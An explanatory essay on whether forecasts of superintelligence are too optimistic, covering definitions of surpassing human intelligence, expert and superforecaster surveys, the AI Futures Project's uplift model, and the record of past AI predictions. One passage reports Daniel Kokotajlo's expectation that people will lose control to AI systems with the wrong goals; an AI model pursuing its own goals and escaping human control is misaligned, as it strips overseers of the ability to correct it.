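# Are forecasts of superintelligence too optimistic, and what do they leave out?

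## What does it mean for AI to surpass human intelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would exceed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Researchers have discussed superintelligence since the 1960s, and as of late 2026 several well-known forecasters expect it within a few years. Some critics think these dates are far too early. Others object to the comparison itself, arguing that describing AI and people only by the tasks they can perform neglects human values. Both disputes depend on the meaning of "surpass", which people use in at least four ways.

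### The definitions of Good and Bostrom

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", an early definition that writers still quote. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that such a machine would start an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines and capability grows very fast.

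In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence more loosely, as any mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (repeated in Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). A machine that people could still beat at one odd task might meet this definition but would fail Good's. Bostrom called his definition tentative and added, in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) reproduces, that it leaves open how anyone would build such a mind and whether it would be conscious.

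These definitions need to be broad. Yorick Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College in London, pointed out that Bostrom's has to refer to many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

### Can one scale hold every kind of intelligence?

The word "exceeds" suggests that intelligence is a quantity, like height, that one mind can have more of than another. The philosopher Vincent Müller, Bostrom's co-author on the earlier paper, complained in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, so that all intelligent agents would fall into a single ranking. He added that neither discusses intelligence at any length.

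The complaint is fair, but it weakens the definitions less than it may appear to. A machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity is superior however the activities are weighted, so the comparison doesn't require a common scale. The weights matter when the machine is better at some activities and worse at others. Suppose an AI scores 0.9 at proving theorems and 0.2 at calming angry customers, while a person scores 0.5 at both. If proving theorems carries three quarters of the weight, the AI wins by 0.725 to 0.5. If calming customers carries three quarters, the AI loses by 0.375 to 0.5.

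The best-known attempt at a single scale comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 to score an agent π by its performance over every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and one that takes ten extra bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The scale depends on it, because any formula of this kind yields a ranking, and a person who cares about different tasks would otherwise have no reason to accept this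 one.

Legg, Hutter and other Google DeepMind researchers wrote the most detailed recent account of what lies beyond AGI, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). They use the score as a guide to what "more intelligent" could mean, not as a literal test. They concede that real systems may have "jagged" abilities, far above human level in some areas and below it in others.

A single score works tolerably well for people because someone who does well on one part of an intelligence test will probably do well on the others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes how psychologists commonly arrange human abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as memory and reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. It is much less safe to assume that an AI that does well on one part of a test will do well on the rest.

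*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises three ways Bostrom distinguished for an intellect to be "super". It might do what a human does, only faster, consist of many lesser intellects working together, or manage intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do. The guide notes that one can multiply the speed of thought by a number, but that nobody has an obvious way to do the same with its quality.

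### Which domains, and which humans?

"Virtually all domains" also presupposes that someone could list the domains. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to list them in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains from the psychologists' hierarchy, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and speed, and weighted each at 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has recently learned.

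Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave motor skills, touch and the specialised know-how of particular jobs out of their test. They list working out what other people think and feel as one of five abilities under reasoning, but they don't list moral judgment. These choices are defensible for a test of core cognition, but a score of 100% could still leave questions about an AI's social and moral abilities open.

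The human side of the comparison is just as unsettled. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most professions as well as "a typical human", one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at roughly the level of the median person and superintelligence far higher. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with only 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. Without a limit on technology, the human standard would rise as tools improved, and in the extreme case people could match a superintelligence by first building one.

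### Four readings of "surpass"

In the narrowest sense, AI surpasses people when it beats them at one task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did this in 1997, when it defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. It worked by searching through chess positions and scoring them, which gave it no ability outside chess, not even at draughts. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superintelligence.

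Progress in board games is evidence of how high machine performance can rise within a domain, but it is little evidence of how many domains machines will master. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. It recalls that human level was not a natural stopping point for Go programs, which went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

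Chess gives sceptics only limited support. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that a single general-purpose model now performs plausibly in a wide range of contexts, which Deep Blue never did. It also warns that "human-level" is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold.

A broader reading concerns paid work. Müller and Bostrom used it in their survey, which asked about machines that could carry out "most human professions", and later admitted that they should have explained "most". It could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people have, and AI could reach those two thresholds decades apart. Much thinking is also unpaid, such as working out how to bring up a child, mend a friendship or vote. AI could take over the cognitive part of most jobs without being better than people at these.

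Good and Bostrom meant something broader still, superiority at all or virtually all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, requires that in every cognitive domain the system be either better than all humans by a significant margin or already perfect. (The second condition covers cases like noughts and crosses, where nobody can do better than a draw against a careful opponent.) The surpassing claim, that AI will exceed human intelligence across domains and not only at particular tasks, uses this broader sense. Forecasters do not always distinguish it from the claim about jobs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describe their "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. These descriptions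 are not equivalent, because many cognitive tasks fall outside white-collar work.

Lastly, some people take "superhuman" to mean a superior kind of being. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he saw "superhumanity" as the essence of the coming change. Müller finds clear religious undertones in talk of omniscient beings and of immortality through leaving the body. The definitions of superintelligence don't support this reading. Bostrom's leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence as they define it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. A system that is better at every cognitive task is a higher being only if we also assume that a being's standing depends on its performance. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" because she thinks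 it hides what matters most about being human.

### Direction, speed and scale

Present-day forecasts attach dates and consequences to the surpassing claim. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the outlook common among people who work on AI safety into three claims:

1. Within a few years, AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and this will greatly speed up progress. The usual name for such a loop is recursive self-improvement.
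2. The process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, where electricity and the internet took decades.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. The third does not follow from the second, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits, takes additional time.

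Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, divides each claim into a view about AI's direction and a view about its speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and society will change more gradually.

The distinction is useful but slightly too generous to forecasters, because the direction of progress is easy to predict. Anyone who said in 1965 that machines would take on more intellectual work was correct, but nobody could have used that prediction to plan anything. Moreover, the claim that AI will surpass humans at "virtually every cognitive task" is about scale. Someone could agree that AI will keep improving and will outperform people at most tasks, and still reject that claim.

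### Two senses of "optimistic"

A forecast of superintelligence can be too optimistic about timing, if AI becomes capable later than predicted, or about outcome, if the arrival of very capable AI is worse for people than the forecaster expects.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both the AI Futures Project's post and its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, shows that a forecaster can be optimistic about timing but pessimistic about outcome. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recorded him saying that AI is slightly more likely than not to take over all AI research in 2027. If that proves too early, Kokotajlo will have been optimistic about timing. But he expects people to lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless AI companies slow down substantially. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing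 It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic can create superintelligence, but expects the attempt to cause damage.

### Terms used in forecasting

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people. The score measures performance on those tasks, and researchers can only infer from it how well a system would do on others.

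The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A system with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions.

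"Median" has two uses. One person's median forecast is the year by which that person thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo, has a median of 2040 for full automation, so he thinks there is a 50% chance that it will come later or never. A group's median is the middle answer. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of handling most professions. The median answer was 2040, but a few very late answers raised the mean to 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 and none in the past.

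Forecasters also need to specify which event they are dating. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several events that people mean by AI "timelines", including the first system with a given ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the result. Lifland and colleagues forecast two events separately. One is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which an AI company would choose its AI with no human researchers over the world's best researchers with no AI. All of them think this is likely in 2027, but they give their Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

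## What do the forecasts predict, and how are they made?

Published forecasts of when AGI and superintelligence will arrive mostly come from surveys of experts, models that extrapolate measured trends, or the judgment of people who run AI companies. In late 2026, the surveys still point to the middle of the century, while the best-known model and two founders of Google DeepMind point to the next few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the dates experts forecast moved substantially closer over the previous five years. At the start of 2026, forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s.

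### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run a panel on AI since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Superforecasters answer the same questions, so the institute can compare people who know AI with people who are good at prediction.

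The panel's eighth survey, Wave 8, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available AI system counts as AGI if it meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
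- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median arrival year of 2047.

It is easy to misread the 2050 figure, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

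The institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This way, the institute doesn't have to test an AI in every occupation, but panelists have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

The institute misinterpreted the answers to an earlier question of this type. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each one as the best match. Its first write-up treated the answers as the probability that each scenario would happen.

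That is a mistake because two panelists can both answer 40% for the rapid scenario while expecting different things. One is sure that progress will be a borderline case, which 40% of the panel will call rapid and 60% moderate. The other thinks there is a 40% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The first sees almost no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 40% chance. The blogger titotal published a full explanation of the error, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report. Wave 8's AGI question avoids the problem because panelists state a probability directly.

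Wave 8 also covered a milestone that is much easier to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizons on software tasks. The institute asked when an AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

All three groups expected an 80% time horizon of three to four hours at the end of 2026, up from one and a half hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

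The experts therefore expect AI to do a day's programming fairly reliably by about 2030, but do not expect AGI until about 2050. They still expect AI to be important before then. The institute asked them to place AI in 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, and on average they gave a 70% chance that it will matter at least as much as electricity, including an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans.

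Superforecasters gave similar answers. They are also the most optimistic group, with 69.8% expecting AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. Most experts nonetheless expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. They know about AI but are not necessarily good at forecasting. The project surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the 2024 respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so their views may have changed.

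AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey method as very similar from round to round. The 2023 round shows how much the dates depend on the question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two ways of asking about human-level AI. The first question was when machines without human help will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second was when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both concern what will be feasible, not what employers will adopt. AI Impacts also gave some people a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability.

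*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first presented the results. The journal version gives a 10% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continues undisrupted. For all occupations, the corresponding dates are 2037 and 2116.

The wording therefore moved the median by 69 years, in a direction that is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. If anything, machines should master every occupation first, because many tasks belong to no occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment, but AI Impacts had told respondents to ignore adoption. More likely, the two questions bring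 different things to mind. Respondents may think of a list of well-defined problems when asked about "every task", and of surgeons, nursery teachers and members of parliament when asked about "every occupation".

There is no obvious reason to prefer either answer. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling them. In the pooled results, the median expert puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. This gives a very different impression from the headline date of 2047 alone.

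The researchers disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the year by which their pooled forecast reached a 50% chance of automation moved from 2060 to 2047 for all tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for all occupations. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers are very uncertain and that their expectations have moved earlier, but it is weak evidence for any particular year.

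### The AI Futures Project's model

A forecaster who builds an explicit model has to state each assumption, so other people can change one and see how the forecast changes. The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Project's model first estimates when a leading AI company will have an Automated Coder, which is AI so good that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then simulates how much automated research would speed up further progress.

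Earlier versions relied on time horizons. The forecasters became dissatisfied with these because nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. With an uplift of 2, an engineer does two days' work in one.

The group explains the approach with a simple version that needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. (An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI contributes.) If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and D is the time in months that uplift minus 1 takes to double, then:

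months until the Automated Coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses are u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings, and at five months each the wait is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. Changing one guess at a time gives these results:

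| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 20 | 26 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |

The formula is most sensitive to the doubling time, because the wait is proportional to it. If uplift minus 1 takes ten months to double instead of five, the wait doubles to 42 months. The other two numbers enter through a logarithm, so errors in them change the wait less. Cutting the present uplift from 2 to 1.5 halves the part that AI contributes, which adds one doubling, or five months. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median figure in the full model, adds less than four months.

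However, estimates of present uplift vary so widely that the choice among them can matter just as much. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, their average estimate was 4. Kokotajlo guesses 2 and treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. If he changed nothing else, his answer would be 44 months with an uplift of 1.04 and 13 months with an uplift of 4.

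The doubling time also rests on thin evidence. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 1.25, then at 4 seven months later. Uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthen the doubling time to about three and a half months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unusually good for its release date. Kokotajlo lengthens it further, to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think progress is slower.

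Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate to the same degree, this would distort the growth rate of uplift less than its level. But if they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm for AI grows, uplift would appear to rise faster than it does.

The full model drops the assumption of a fixed doubling time. It assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and it tracks the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and AI's contribution to research. Since August it has also included the time a company needs to retrain its systems after discovering a better method, which makes very rapid acceleration less likely.

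The forecasters combine the uplift estimate with two others. One still uses time horizons, and the other uses revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability. For the revenue estimate, they have to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident.

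That agreement should be given little weight, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three. The group also acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked numbers that fit what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results first. Each forecaster then adjusts the model's output by hand. Eli Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The model makes the reasoning much easier to criticise than a date alone would, but much of the forecast is still personal judgment.

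The group now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI is possible before 2028. These dates are earlier than its August calculations would suggest. With Kokotajlo's central guesses, the simple formula doesn't predict even the Automated Coder until 2028, and replacing a company's researchers should be harder than replacing its programmers. Halstead's view has moved especially far since the summer. All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

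### The judgment of company leaders

Heads of AI companies usually give a date without a calculation that others could check. They know about unreleased systems and what their companies plan to build, but they also need investors and recruits to believe that progress will be fast. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that, despite this incentive, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about timing over the previous 18 months, while experts and superforecasters expected too little progress.

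Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just high scores on narrow tests. In the "Einstein Test" Hassabis has proposed, researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Few people could pass that test, so AGI by his standard would be far more capable than an average worker.

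Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI moved closer during 2026, as reported in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take one. Without the extra year either way, that meant mid-2029 to mid-2031. His October range was late 2028 to late 2029, so the latest date moved about 20 months closer in four months. Kanchwala cautions that other outlets report different earlier figures, so it is uncertain exactly how his forecast changed.

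DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg defines two kinds of AGI. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

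### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

The forecasts attach their dates to quite different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would choose AI alone over the world's best researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Legg | AI handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
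| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Superforecasters, Wave 8 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Wave 8 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |

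Forecasters can appear to disagree when they are only using different definitions. The AI Impacts questions include physical work, so they require robots that can fit pipes and care for the sick. Hassabis could be right about cognitive abilities in 2029 even if machines could not do every job for decades afterwards, so the researchers' dates of 2047 and 2116 contradict his less directly than they seem to.

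Forecasters can also give similar dates for AGI while defining it differently. Legg appears to expect minimal AGI around 2028. Hassabis appears to expect AGI around the same time, but his AGI could rediscover general relativity, so it resembles what Legg calls full AGI. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2034, somewhat later than Hassabis expects it.

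The largest disagreement remains after allowing for all this. The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat top experts, while Wave 8's AGI only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. Despite this higher standard of skill, the project gives its AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The Wave 8 panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

Some of Wave 8's other conditions are stricter. A single occupation that AI could not do would delay AGI by its definition, as would a company keeping its best system private or a price more than five times the cost of human labour. These conditions could account for a few years of the gap, but probably not most of it.

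The two groups are much closer on programming. The panel's superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and its experts expect this by 2030. An Automated Coder would have to do considerably more, but these dates suggest that both groups expect rapid progress in coding. They differ much more over how long AI will then take to gain the remaining cognitive abilities. The AI Futures Project expects this to take a few years at most, because automated coding would greatly speed up AI research, whereas the panel's median expert expects it to take about two decades.

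## Have earlier forecasts proved too optimistic?

Predictions that machines would soon match people at everything have failed whenever their date has passed. Since 2022, however, most forecasters have guessed too low on narrower questions, such as how well AI would score on a benchmark or how much money AI companies would earn. It is not obvious which record is the better guide to superintelligence.

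### The early misses

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made the best-known early forecast, that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers usually date it to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces it to 1960. Twenty years after either date, computers could not hold an ordinary conversation. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took forty years.

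In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. People can therefore stay employed alongside machines that are better at everything. He expected these jobs to include work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and some work that depends on dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. But Simon's caveat was about employment, and he was still wrong about what machines would be able to do.

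I. J. Good postponed his predicted dates as time passed. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, 24 years later, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines.

A more extreme forecast is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was carelessly written, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

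Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, but 42% thought it would take more than 50. The optimists went wrong partly because some of them believed that chess depended on the same principles as all other intelligent behaviour, so a machine that mastered chess would have most of what it needed for the rest. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods then in use, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right.

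The embarrassment made researchers more cautious, and after about 1973 few of them discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser finds that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about programs that copied specialists' decisions in narrow fields. At a conference in 2006, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another fifty said it would never happen.

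The early failures are weak evidence that human-level AI is still far off. Until it exists, every predicted arrival date that passes will have been wrong, whether the technology is five years away or five hundred. The failures do show that eminent researchers can be wrong by decades, and that success at one impressive task can mislead them about the rest.

### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Expectations had settled around the middle of the century by the time Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts about when machines would be able to do most human professions. They invited 549 people and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

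Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon afterwards machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Participants in AGI conferences put the 30-year chance at 90%, while the most-cited AI researchers put it at 50%.

People who thought the subject foolish may have declined to answer. Dreyfus declined and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show whether skeptics had been more likely to decline.

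It is too early to judge this survey's accuracy. It gave a 10% chance by 2022, so the lack of a result by then does not show that the forecast was wrong, and its median date, 2040, is still 14 years away. Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions of AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. Their survey's median was about 27 years ahead. AI Impacts' 2023 median for machines outperforming people at every task was 24 years ahead, as was the median expert's date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. The pattern is loose, because the definitions differ and the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a date 38 years ahead, but it is a reason to suspect that forecasters sometimes answer "about 25 years" when they don't know.

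### The tournament of 2022

The first large test with scored probabilities was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

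Four of the resolved questions concerned AI's performance on tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

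| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030, and superforecasters had expected it in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

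One result given a 2.3% chance would prove little, because unlikely things sometimes happen. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about one in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four. Both groups were still surprised in the same direction.

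The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than a simple assumption that every current trend would continue.

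### Benjamin Todd's scoring

By 2025 forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress, but many still expected too little. In March 2025 Todd, a writer, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he scored his own and other people's forecasts.

One of Todd's largest misses was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had predicted faster progress than most of the experts and superforecasters who answered the same question.

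Forecasts about famous unsolved problems were further off. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems for which a US institute offered a million dollars each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years before the survey's median date. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that it would happen soon, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

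Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd's median forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may be too high.

Most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd predicted six hours, and that forecast appears to be on track.

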